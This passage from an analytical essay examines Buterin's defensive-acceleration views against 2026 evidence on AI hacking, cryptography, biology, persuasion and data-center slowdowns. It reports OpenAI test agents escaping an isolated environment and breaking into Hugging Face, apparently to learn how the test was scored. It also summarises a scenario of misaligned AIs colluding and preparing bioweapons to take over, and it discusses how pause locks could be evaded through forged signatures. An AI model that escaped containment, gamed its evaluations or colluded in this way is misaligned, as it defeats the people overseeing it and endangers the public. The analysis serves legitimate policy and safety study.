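Buterin claimed only that doom is "far from a slam-dunk" in each field, and he warned against acting as if his own arguments were nearly certain. That claim is enough to criticize people who treat defeat as inevitable. But the burden of proof is much higher for somebody deciding whether to build a superintelligence, who would need good reason to think that the defenses will work.

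Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages, running to about 2035, that explained who builds the defenses and when. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck because, for example, nobody could make the loyal analysts before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining whoever tried.

A later scenario tested part of Buterin's idea. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), which Steven Veld wrote with help from Kokotajlo's team, gives OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind. One company's AI is trustworthy, but two misaligned AIs cooperate, gain influence over more than a dozen governments, and begin preparing bioweapons. They estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over and settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space.

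In Veld's story, humanity survives largely because a capable AI is on its side, which supports Buterin's emphasis on rivals. The defenses are less reassuring, because Veld thinks the misaligned AIs would have succeeded with more time by exploiting whichever field most favored attack. The deal also depends on shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI compute, the low end of Buterin's range, for several months while factories make chips that can enforce it. Veld notes that this works only because people had already invested in the hardware controls. The story is fiction, and Veld assumed that making AI trustworthy would be slightly easier than in the original, but in it a capable rival is not enough without a compute cut.

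### What Buterin concluded about policy

Buterin favored slowing AI development even with better defenses. He wrote that superintelligence would be less risky in ten years than in three, and less risky still in thirty. He found it hard to say how to slow development, especially after the failure of SB-1047, but thought a treaty on the most advanced hardware would probably be the least intrusive and most robust way. Some of the technology that protects hardware from hackers could also help inspectors verify such a treaty. He warned again that militaries and those close to them would seek exemptions, and that a slowdown that left only military AI advancing might increase the danger.

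He was equally worried about letting one actor dominate, even a well-meaning one, because nobody else could resist the leading AI if it turned out to be misaligned. He therefore thought that racing to beat China and opposing open models were both riskier than many people assumed, though he did not think that making a model open justified advancing the frontier. He had the same objection to the scenario's happier ending, where it is unclear how humanity ever stops depending on the loyalty of one superintelligent mind.

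Kokotajlo agreed with him about open models and the danger of a single dominant AI. Kokotajlo wanted international control of AI development, which he thought could work even if attack generally beats defense. Another commenter doubted that a treaty with real force could get past the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

They disagreed more about Buterin's advice to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting all the wolves, meaning to make people and infrastructure harder to harm instead of watching everyone for threats. Kokotajlo also preferred armor where it was feasible, but he thought superintelligence was like murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armor. He argued that weaker AIs might safely be misaligned, but the most powerful ones had to be trustworthy. Buterin's reply to this kind of argument is that a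 powerful AI could take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

### Whether this fits with January 2025

Buterin was more confident in defense in July than in January. In January, he worried mainly that there might be too little time to build defenses. By July, he was arguing that AI would also speed up that work, and that a bioweapon was quite unlikely to wipe out humanity in the way the scenario describes.

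The two essays are still consistent because they address different questions. In January he asked which restrictions he would support if the danger was high and time was short, and in July he asked whether people would be helpless if AI advanced that fast. Someone can think defenses have a fair chance and also want more time to improve the odds.

Buterin also became firmer about slowing AI. In July he preferred a hardware treaty and did not mention liability, which had been his first choice in January. He was not yet calling for an immediate slowdown, since in December he again preferred to prepare a pause button instead.

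The July argument supports slower growth better than a sudden, deep cut. It relies on AIs other than the leader to help install filters, check code and advise officials. Slower growth would leave those AIs running, give builders more years to work, and perhaps give competitors more chance to catch up.

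## 2026: evidence on whether defenses are keeping up

Buterin's 2025 case for defense relied mostly on what AI should make possible. In 2026, researchers and governments produced evidence to compare with it. Most of that evidence concerns attackers, because researchers can measure a simulated attack in a laboratory in a few days but can't count a defense until people have installed it in buildings and computers.

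### Break-ins on practice networks

Attackers' tools have most clearly improved in software, the area Buterin was most hopeful about. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds practice networks called cyber ranges and lets models try to break into them without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to capture it.

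In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, an industrial-equipment range that no model had completed before.

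AISI also estimates the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, which is nearly 6-fold growth a year, and the next two leading models beat that trend. The figures for those two models are uncertain because the models solved almost all of the longest tasks, and AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more.

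The early ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The simulated company keeps its office, management and research systems separate, protects its internal traffic, and runs software on each machine that looks for attacks. AISI did not plant a way in. The models started without login details and had to recover a scrambled form of the research network's administrator password.

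On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI said the models had formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges.

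A mistake in the network's setup made the test easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected systems from the start. AISI had also removed the models' safeguards against hacking, turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and left out human defenders. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought the practice network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. It had no real users and none of the forgotten old machines that companies accumulate.

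AISI measured only the attacker's costs, which are one side of the offense-defense balance. A company could pay the same $168 to attack its own network, then fix the weakness it found before anyone else exploited it. This applies Buterin's argument about bugs to whole networks, and if every company did it, a cheap and reliable attacker might even help defenders. But if the weakness is in a product the company bought, it may have to wait for the manufacturer to fix it. The company also has to repeat the test whenever its network changes or a better model comes out.

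### The attack on Hugging Face

One of the year's most important real attacks happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. The agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Zvi wrote in *AI #178* that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the following month and thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

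Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, which gives some support to Buterin's preference for strengthening potential victims' defenses over watching for threats. However, Hugging Face's defenses did not keep the agents out. And because the agents were apparently focused on a test, the incident gives little indication of how much damage a hostile attacker could have done in the same three days.

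The attack also gives some weight to the objection that the AIs running people's defenses may not be loyal to those people. Zvi thought OpenAI was wrong to treat the incident largely as a problem of weak isolation. He thought the models would use methods that their users had plainly tried to block if that let them finish a task. A company that used such a model to guard its network would be relying on a model with the same disposition that produced the attack.

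### Giving defenders the first look

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of firms. Dean Ball's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, a newsletter essay about how governments should react to the model, argues that sharing it with software companies favors defense. The flaws the model finds already existed, and foreign intelligence services may have been using some of them for years. Companies that maintain software have a clear interest in fixing it, whereas governments also spy and sometimes keep flaws secret so that they can use them. Ball therefore worries that an overreaction to Mythos would give more control to the only legitimate actors who benefit from insecure software.

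AISI says defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, but a count of flaws would not by itself show whether defenses are keeping up. In an invented example, a program has 1,000 flaws, a model finds 900 of them, and the developer repairs them all. An attacker who gets the same model six months later will find very little, because the model will mostly search where the defender already did. An attacker with a better model may find some of the remaining 100. Early access therefore protects better against attackers who later get the same model than against those who have a better one.

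The repairs also protect only those who install them. Early access raises a problem particular to d/acc, because somebody has to decide who counts as a defender. When Ball wrote, the US government was asking Anthropic not to release Mythos beyond its small group, so a company and a government were making that decision between them. It was sensible to start with large software firms, since their repairs reach billions of people. But a small hospital or a foreign water company would have had to wait for others to protect it, which is hard to reconcile with Buterin's wish to spread defensive power widely.

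### New attacks on cryptography

Much of the defense Buterin has in mind relies on cryptography. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update is genuine, and his proposal for anonymous website accounts needs zero-knowledge proofs. Most of today's public-key systems rely on elliptic curves or the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a big enough quantum computer could break both. Governments and companies are therefore moving to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Its leading methods use lattices, grids of points in many dimensions. A slower and bulkier alternative uses hashes, functions that turn any data into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse.

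In early October 2026, Buterin warned that AI could upset these plans. According to The Block's *'Don't rush anything'* (2026), he wrote that most people had assumed "elliptic curves broken, hashes safe, lattices safe", but he saw a good chance that two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken lattices. He pointed to RSA, an older system based on factoring, whose keys have to be nearly 400 bytes long instead of 64 because mathematicians found much faster ways to factor numbers. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years* reported that he suggested elliptic curves and lattices might have similar weaknesses that people have not been clever enough to find.

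Less than eight weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results from unreleased Claude models. One gives a quantum algorithm that outperforms earlier methods on some of the mathematical problems behind two American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. A panel of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations with at least 302 digits (the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80), according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

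Anthropic said the result made it less confident in the long run about structured lattices, the efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers made it more confident in the unstructured kind. One cryptocurrency executive called the release a "nothingburger", but Buterin took it as a reason to look for backups. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he says people "desperately need" alternatives for systems that compute on encrypted data. He had noted in October that hashes alone are enough for signatures and proofs but, as mathematicians have long known, not for public-key encryption.

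More serious news came on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography already in use. It urged operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had published, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* attributes the unpublished findings to OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight companies, including these two, backed the call to move as soon as possible (the text is in Google's *Supporting the U.S. government's guidance on post-quantum cryptography*).

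CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA called the danger a "significant threat", but said in a joint statement with two other agencies the same day that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Both can be true if the attack is narrow or still expensive. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he could not give all the details yet (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve. This may hint at where the weakness lies, but outsiders can't yet tell how much attacks have improved.

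Some of the gain in defense is measurable. In April 2026, Cloudflare reported that over 50% of the human traffic it handles used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026). By December, the figure was 73% of connections from people's browsers. This is fast for an internet-wide change, and most of those people never noticed it because browser makers and Cloudflare did the work. But Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears* reports that only 18% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites, support these methods. The certificates that prove a website's identity also still use older cryptography. Cloudflare now plans to start replacing them in 2027 instead of around 2029.

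Some of the damage from broken encryption also cannot be repaired. Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them once they learn how, and the NSA says they are already doing this. A message sent in 2026 that must stay secret until 2036 therefore needs encryption that will still resist attacks in 2036. A software company can fix a bug after somebody finds it, but the fix will not protect messages that were already recorded, so Buterin's confidence in software does not fully carry over to encryption.

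The new standards might also turn out to be the weak ones. The NSA requires ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Both belong to the family that Anthropic's paper cast doubt on. The panel of cryptographers still recommended moving, because much smaller quantum computers would break elliptic curves and RSA. It also advised combining methods that rely on different mathematics and building systems that let people quickly replace any one of them.

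### What this means for the signature lock

The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) reports an NSA warning that hardware roots of trust, the keys and code a device uses to check everything else in it, may be difficult to update during the device's lifetime. The NSA said buyers who choose badly could face "costly hardware replacement".

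Buterin's pause button relies on keys stored in chips of this kind. Manufacturers would need about five years to build the lock into 99% of the world's compute. The cryptography in the first chips would therefore have to stay secure for at least that long, plus the length of the pause, while AI systems kept getting better at mathematics.

Anyone who learned to forge the signatures could write the weekly message themselves and keep their machines running whatever the three bodies decided. Forgery couldn't stop anyone's machines, because the lock stops a machine only when a signature is missing. As with a tampered chip, outsiders might notice nothing until a body refused to sign. The governments best able to break codes could then keep their machines running through the pause.

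Engineers can reduce this risk if they plan for it before production starts. Hash-based signatures are too large for many uses, but size hardly matters for a message that a machine checks once a week. The three bodies could also use signatures based on three different kinds of mathematics, but a forger would have to break all three methods only if all three bodies refused to sign. If one refused, breaking its method would be enough, so it would be safer for every body to sign each message with several methods at once. Software updates for the chip need the same protection, since anyone who could forge an update might be able to remove the lock.

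### Biology

The best evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work is a randomized trial of 153 people without laboratory experience, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. Of those who had help from AI models, 5.2% reached the trial's main goal, as did 6.6% of those without it. With groups of about equal size, that is roughly four people compared with five.

This is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, which seem not to have turned novices into competent biologists. But nine successes in total are too few to rule out that AI nearly doubled a novice's chances, or that it cut them sharply. The models tested are also out of date, so the trial can't show how much the models of late 2026 would help. OpenAI's models went from failing every run of Zero Energy to passing every completed one within a few releases, although hacking, unlike lab work, doesn't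 require steady hands or sterile equipment. The trial also didn't test people who already have some training, the group that worries biosecurity experts most.

Faster vaccine development is the clearest defensive gain, but it came before the current AI models. Regulators authorized the first COVID vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. The previous record, for mumps in the 1960s, was about four years. The United States also set up a national wastewater monitoring system in 2020, and in 2023 the engineering society ASHRAE published a standard for controlling infectious particles in indoor air. But publishing a standard doesn't ensure that buildings install filters, and wastewater programs mostly look for a set list of germs, whereas Buterin wanted monitors that would also detect new ones.

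How much these measures help depends heavily on how many places have them. Buterin guessed that clean air could cut the spread of an airborne disease 4-fold. If that is true of well-equipped buildings, and a fifth of all infections would otherwise happen in them, spread falls by only 15%. If half would happen there, it falls by 37.5%. Even a 3-fold cut would require clean air in the places where almost 90% of infections happen. The technology could therefore work as well as Buterin hopes and still do little for many years.

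### Persuasion

Attackers have made measurable progress in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations matter because people often tell researchers they have changed their minds when they would not act on it. But donating is a small step compared with abandoning one's defenses, and it is unclear how many people would sit through such a conversation outside a study.

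Community Notes, Buterin's main example of info defense, has also had some measured success. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that people reposted a misleading post 46% less once a note appeared on it. But over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only about 12%, because most people had already seen the post by the time the note arrived. This supports the complaint Buterin reported in 2024 that notes come too late.

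The two studies are hard to compare. Notes work only on public posts, so other users can't annotate what an AI tells someone in a private conversation. The loyal personal AI that Buterin proposed in 2025 is the defense that fits this attack. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI's persuasiveness with that of debaters and canvassers, but only on unaided people, so their results don't show how well someone with such an AI would resist persuasion.

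### How long the head start lasts

Developers of closed models can monitor their users, refuse dangerous requests, and give defenders access first. Those controls stop working once an equally capable open-weight model exists, because anyone can run it privately and remove its safeguards. The defenders' head start is the time open-weight models take to catch up, which Epoch AI has put at about four months in general and AISI has put at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

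Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models should have matched its hacking skills between August and November. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. AISI removed the safeguards from the Astra models before testing them on Zero Energy, so its results are a reasonable indication of what people could do with a downloadable model of the same ability.

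Whether four to seven months is enough depends on the job:

| Defensive job | Time needed or allowed |
|---|---|
| Repairing a known flaw in a system connected to the internet | Hours, if people follow the NCSC's advice |
| Developing the first COVID vaccine | Under 11 months |
| Post-quantum key exchange in the US government's most important systems | 4.5 years |
| Post-quantum signatures in the same systems | 5.5 years |

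The last two rows run from a June 2026 government memo to its deadlines at the end of 2030 and 2031, as reported in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Other systems under the memo have until 2035. These dates are limits rather than estimates, and some agencies will probably finish sooner after the NSA's warning. Even so, both periods are around ten times as long as the head start. Cleaning the air in most buildings would presumably also take years.

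The head start is therefore much more useful for software than for anything people have to buy and install. This supports Buterin's view that cyber defense is the most promising field. But it weakens his claim that strong fields can make up for weak ones, since the slower fields will still lack defenses when the head start ends.

The lag can be shorter when attackers don't have to wait for a public model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to the company that had built them, so Hugging Face had no head start. A thief who copied a closed model wouldn't have to wait either. Developers can lengthen the head start by giving defenders access well before release, or by warning them privately about a discovery, as the AI companies did with cryptography. Zvi noted that week that some new capabilities could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead.

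Months of warning also help only organizations that act on them. Haigh told British organizations to fix flaws "within hours, not days", take offline any old systems they can't monitor, and keep tested backups. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. An organization that has ignored it for years could have a fix available for the whole head start and still be open to attack at the end.

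## 2026: support for slower data-center growth, and who shares it

In November 2026 Buterin said publicly that slower data-center growth would probably be a good thing. It would give people more time to install the defenses he wants, many of which take years. Unlike the pause button, which was for an emergency, slower growth was something he favored now.

Buterin had made a narrower complaint on 9 February, when he revisited a post from two years earlier about how Ethereum could be useful to AI. He wrote that his view of how civilization should build AGI was about "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration". Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the new post as a warning about the speed of AGI development, but the sentence above, which it quotes, is mainly about direction.

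He described things to build. People would use AI models privately, running them on their own machines where possible and using cryptographic proofs to check how models behave. AI agents would pay one another through Ethereum and post deposits that they could lose by breaking a deal, so that strangers could trade without a company as an intermediary. Developers could do all of this without giving up any chips, so his position in February was still close to his position in 2023.

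### The post of 8 November

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a Ballotpedia count reported in *Crypto Bubble Check* (Frances, 2026). A "yes" vote on 28 of them would restrict building through bans or moratoriums. Democrats won widely in the midterm elections the same day, and *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) calls the backlash against data centers a crucial element in those victories. Senator Sanders responded to the vote by calling for a national moratorium.

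Buterin posted five days later. He disagreed with what he called the "strong emotional reaction" against the anti-data-center movement, and gave three reasons that he said did not depend on "doomer arguments":

1. The delay is short. Because algorithms keep improving, today's data centers will be able to do in four years, and probably sooner, what more and bigger ones could have done in two.
2. The time is useful. People need as much of it as they can get to protect the world against cybersecurity problems and biological risks.
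3. Science barely slows. Many things besides AI hold research back, so slowing AI by a year would slow research by much less than a year.

He concluded that "a slowdown in compute hyper-scaling seems quite net good", and that even if he was wrong, the mistake would be no worse than at least ten other things in politics.

When Sanders called for a moratorium earlier, Buterin preferred to prepare a pause button. In the November post he welcomed slower growth but didn't endorse a national ban on construction, so he didn't quite reverse that position. But his conditions had changed a great deal since January 2025, when he would support a pause button only if liability proved too weak, and would press it only after warning signs. He attached no such test to slower growth. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could accept all three reasons for it.

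Frances writes that the post fits what Buterin has argued since 2023. It fits his view that protective technology should come first, but in 2023 he also argued that delaying technology was extremely harmful. In his first and third reasons, he answers that argument. He now thinks that slowing data-center construction delays AI less than people expect, and that it delays the benefits of technology even less.

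### How much delay slower growth would cause

The first reason is easy to check with growth rates. Suppose hardware grows by a factor *h* each year and methods improve by a factor *a*. In two years, effective compute grows by (*h* × *a*)². If hardware stops growing, better methods alone take *t* years to produce the same gain, where *aᵗ* = (*h* × *a*)². This takes four years if methods improve as fast as hardware grew before the stop, and less if they improve faster.

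Epoch AI puts hardware growth at about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows how long developers would wait for the effective compute they would otherwise have had in two years. It uses the same three rates of algorithmic progress that were used to calculate the effect of a sudden cut.

| Rate at which methods improve | Hardware stops growing | Hardware grows 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold a year | 3.0 years | 2.5 years |
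| 3-fold a year | 3.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold every two years | 5.3 years | 3.1 years |

Buterin's estimate of four years or less holds at the two faster rates, even if nobody adds another chip. It fails if a shortage of chips for experiments slows research by half. He supported slower growth, which causes a much smaller delay than a complete stop. At the middle rate, the delay is about eight months.

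But the table also shows a tension in his case. A slowdown delays dangerous capabilities as much as useful ones that need the same effective compute. If methods improve 6-fold a year, a complete stop to hardware growth delays everyone's progress by a year and gives defenders one extra year. The faster methods improve, the less progress is lost to a slowdown and the less time defenders gain from it. Faster improvement also shortens the delay that a sudden compute cut can produce.

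Conversely, opponents of a slowdown can't easily argue that it would be ruinous for medicine and also too brief to help anyone protect themselves, unless they think medicine and protection depend on AI to very different degrees.

This makes the third reason the most important. Suppose a treatment needs two years of design work and six years of trials, and a new AI would double the speed of the design work. If researchers get the AI immediately, they finish designing in one year. If it arrives a year late, they have already done half the work and finish the rest in six months. The year's delay to the AI has set back a project of seven or eight years by six months. If the trials have a long waiting list, it may not delay the project at all.

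The example works because people can start without the AI. If the design is beyond human ability, the whole project has to wait for the AI and is a year late. So Buterin's third reason is more convincing for research that AI speeds up than for discoveries that only a much stronger AI could make.

Some attacks have bottlenecks too. A person who wants to make a pathogen needs equipment, materials and practice, so slowing AI by a year might slow that person by much less than a year. Hacking has far fewer bottlenecks, because the attacker can do nearly everything on a computer. The argument therefore seems strongest where AI gives attackers an immediate advantage while defenders have to buy and install things. Hospitals and water companies, for example, take years to replace old machines, and their progress depends more on budgets than on the quality of the latest AI model.

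Slower building also has an advantage over a short, deep cut. Much of the delay from a pause disappears when stored chips are switched on afterwards, whereas slower building leaves fewer chips and data centers to switch on. The delay also grows the longer the slowdown lasts. If methods improve 3-fold a year and no new hardware is added, a capability that was two years away arrives about 20 months late, and one that was four years away arrives more than three years late. A slowdown therefore avoids the main difficulty with Buterin's pause, which has to begin at exactly the right moment.

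Slower data-center growth would leave all existing chips running, though, so it could not stop an AI that was already dangerous. It would also lengthen the wait for a pause lock built only into new machines.

### Slowing down by local vote

A slowdown that begins with local votes fits d/acc better in one respect than anything Buterin had proposed before. In 2023 he concluded that groups without a central authority are bad at penalizing people, which made it hard to see how a decentralized world could restrain an AI developer. A town that refuses a data center restrains the developer without needing permission from a world government or an international body, and without giving any official a shutoff switch that could be misused elsewhere.

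A town can block a data center only within its own borders, so the company can build in the next county or in another country. If 28 places ban construction and there is enough land and electricity elsewhere, total data-center construction worldwide may hardly change. A slowdown in the United States alone would also not provide the equal footing between countries that Buterin asked for in January 2025.

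Local voters may not share Buterin's goal of slowing AI. Someone who opposes a data center because of noise or electricity bills might accept a quieter one with its own power plant, which would not slow AI. Such voters help him only while they favor the same restriction he does.

The same is true of people who expect slower growth for commercial reasons. MacCarthy and Klaus argue that investors were losing confidence before the election because revenue from AI seemed unlikely to justify the spending. They cite an October estimate from the research firm Gartner that through 2030 the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. They think slower construction would let developers concentrate on useful applications.

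If investors are holding back because AI earns too little, some of the slowdown would have happened without any ballot measure. Those investors will return when AI earns more, which could happen because a new model is dramatically more capable. The slowdown might then end just when people worried about safety most want it to continue.

### The dispute over Plan C

On 28 November, in *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) discussed the related question of whether people who fear dangerous AI should try to build it first. He was answering Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and helped write AI 2027.

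SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for a position he opposes. Zvi quotes his definition in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. By that definition, SURA's supporters think companies worried about alignment (making an AI's goals match human values) should stop developing AI even if their rivals continue. They also think worried employees should quit, whatever their role, and worried countries should restrict AI without waiting for others.

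In Zvi's summary, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Alexander calls efforts to get one Plan A and groups the alternatives as Plan C. He wants people to work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He thinks SURA damages Plan C because that plan works better if the leading companies care about alignment, and they will probably care less if all the employees who care leave.

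In Buterin's description of Plan C, companies that care about alignment race to get as far ahead of the others as they can. When they are about to create dangerous superintelligence, they agree among themselves to pause and devote all their effort to making one AI safe. They release it at the last moment before their less careful rivals catch up.

Press accounts describe a more forceful plan than Buterin's. In EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), the leading laboratories push for a worldwide halt and later distribute the gains. In Buterin's version nobody stops the rivals, so the companies have to finish all the safety work before the rivals catch up. If their lead is five months and the work takes eight, they must release an AI they don't trust or let somebody else go first. A worldwide halt would give them more time, but they or their government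 would need enough power to impose it, and d/acc was meant to avoid that kind of central power.

Buterin bases his own objection on an argument Alexander made in the 2010s. Alexander called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, since a bad person's punch hurts as much as a good person's, and people who rely on symmetric weapons win only by luck, however good their cause.

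Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because a company that wrongly believes it is trustworthy can race just as fast as one that is trustworthy. He compares Alexander's plan with a nationalistic post by an American technology entrepreneur, and finds the plan much more thoughtful in tone but almost identical in practice. The reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

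He also asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. Suppose three laboratories each believe that their own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and that a rival's has only a 50% chance. Each would skip some safety work to finish first, even if that lowered its own chance to 70%, because 70% is still better than 50%. If all three do so, none gains on the others, and even if each was right about its own AI, the world ends up with one that is 70% likely to be safe instead of 80%.

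EconoTimes reports that Buterin expects laboratories that consider themselves careful to start treating one another's speed or weaker safeguards as threats. Pressure to stay ahead would reward secrecy, and fewer and fewer people would count as trustworthy. He thinks AI culture in the San Francisco Bay Area has already shifted from building large coalitions to building small ones.

Alexander could reply that the others will race anyway, so a careful company that refuses to compete would only hand the lead to a careless one. Buterin asks which rule would be good for everyone to follow, while Alexander asks what to do when most people won't follow it. The three laboratories in the example could all benefit from an agreement to keep their safety work, but if only one of them kept it, that laboratory might lose.

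The strength of the reply depends on whether companies respond to one another. If companies speed up mainly because their rivals do, one that slows down also reduces the pressure on the others. If each would go at full speed regardless, following Buterin's rule means giving up a lot for little effect. Companies have made pauses and safety commitments in 2026 that their rivals later matched, but they have also resumed training, so the year's events don't clearly support either man's position.

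Plan C also relies on several things being true at once. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin questions whether anyone can align a powerful system, whether developers can separate its capabilities from its safety, and whether the leader can keep control while hurrying. He also doubts that rival laboratories would cooperate once one of them had pulled ahead. If each of these four had an independent 80% chance of working out, the plan would succeed about 41% of the time. Alexander could fairly answer that a global pause requires just as many things to go right.

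Zvi criticizes Alexander on different grounds. He thinks a person helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue, and that employees who quit and raise the alarm do achieve something. But he thinks the practical differences are smaller than they look, since Alexander still supports working for a global pause.

### Open models and shared control

Buterin writes in the essay that he has only medium confidence about the direction of AI, and that anyone with more is "totally crazy". He begins with two views of the future, and Plan C troubles him on both. If AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, he finds it natural to want everyone to share it, so that a few people in one country don't decide who gets second-class access. If superintelligence may be powerful enough to destroy the world within three years, he finds it natural to ask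 why people who believe this are still building it.

His alternative, as EconoTimes summarizes it, combines open models, widely distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. He thinks open-weight models would reduce closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. He also sympathizes with the Chinese and other laboratories that release such models, and finds it hard to take seriously the complaint that they are "distillation attackers" who copy American models.

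Distillation is a practical problem for Plan C, whether or not it is ethical. A company that sells access to its best model lets competitors train their own models on its answers, which shortens its lead. The company could keep the model secret, but then it would lose revenue and the public would know less about what it was building.

Open models are harder to reconcile with a slowdown. If free models always follow a few months behind, investors have less reason to pay for an expensive lead, so the race might slow. But open models would keep working on small machines during a pause, and they shorten the defenders' head start. Buterin accepts that drawback because he worries about what a small group would do with a model that most people could not use. The case for open models weakens if a single one could let one person cause a catastrophe, since nobody can recall it after release.

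The essay's last part covers how Buterin would pursue safety if he were more convinced about superintelligence and more opposed to open weights. EconoTimes reports one suggestion for limiting control of a model, a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) across several jurisdictions, so no organization would hold a complete copy.

One way to do this is to split the model's calculations into three successive parts and run each in a different country, with each passing its result to the next. A thief would have to steal all three parts, and any country could stop the model by turning off its own. Passing results between countries slows the model. If the sites are 10,000 kilometers apart, a signal through optical fiber takes about 50 milliseconds to travel between two of them. Each word fragment requires a full circuit, which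 takes about 150 milliseconds, so a single conversation could produce fewer than seven fragments a second. That may be enough for a person reading the answer, but it is slow for an agent doing a long task.

Neither of EconoTimes' reports on the essay mentions the pause button. The sandbox has a similar structure, though, because it lets any one of several independent parties stop the system. The main difference is that a missing signature would stop nearly all the world's industrial AI hardware, while a country that withheld its part of a split model would stop only that model. A veto in the sandbox would therefore be much less disruptive, but the sandbox does nothing about a developer who never agreed to split its weights.

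### Plan A and a switch for two governments

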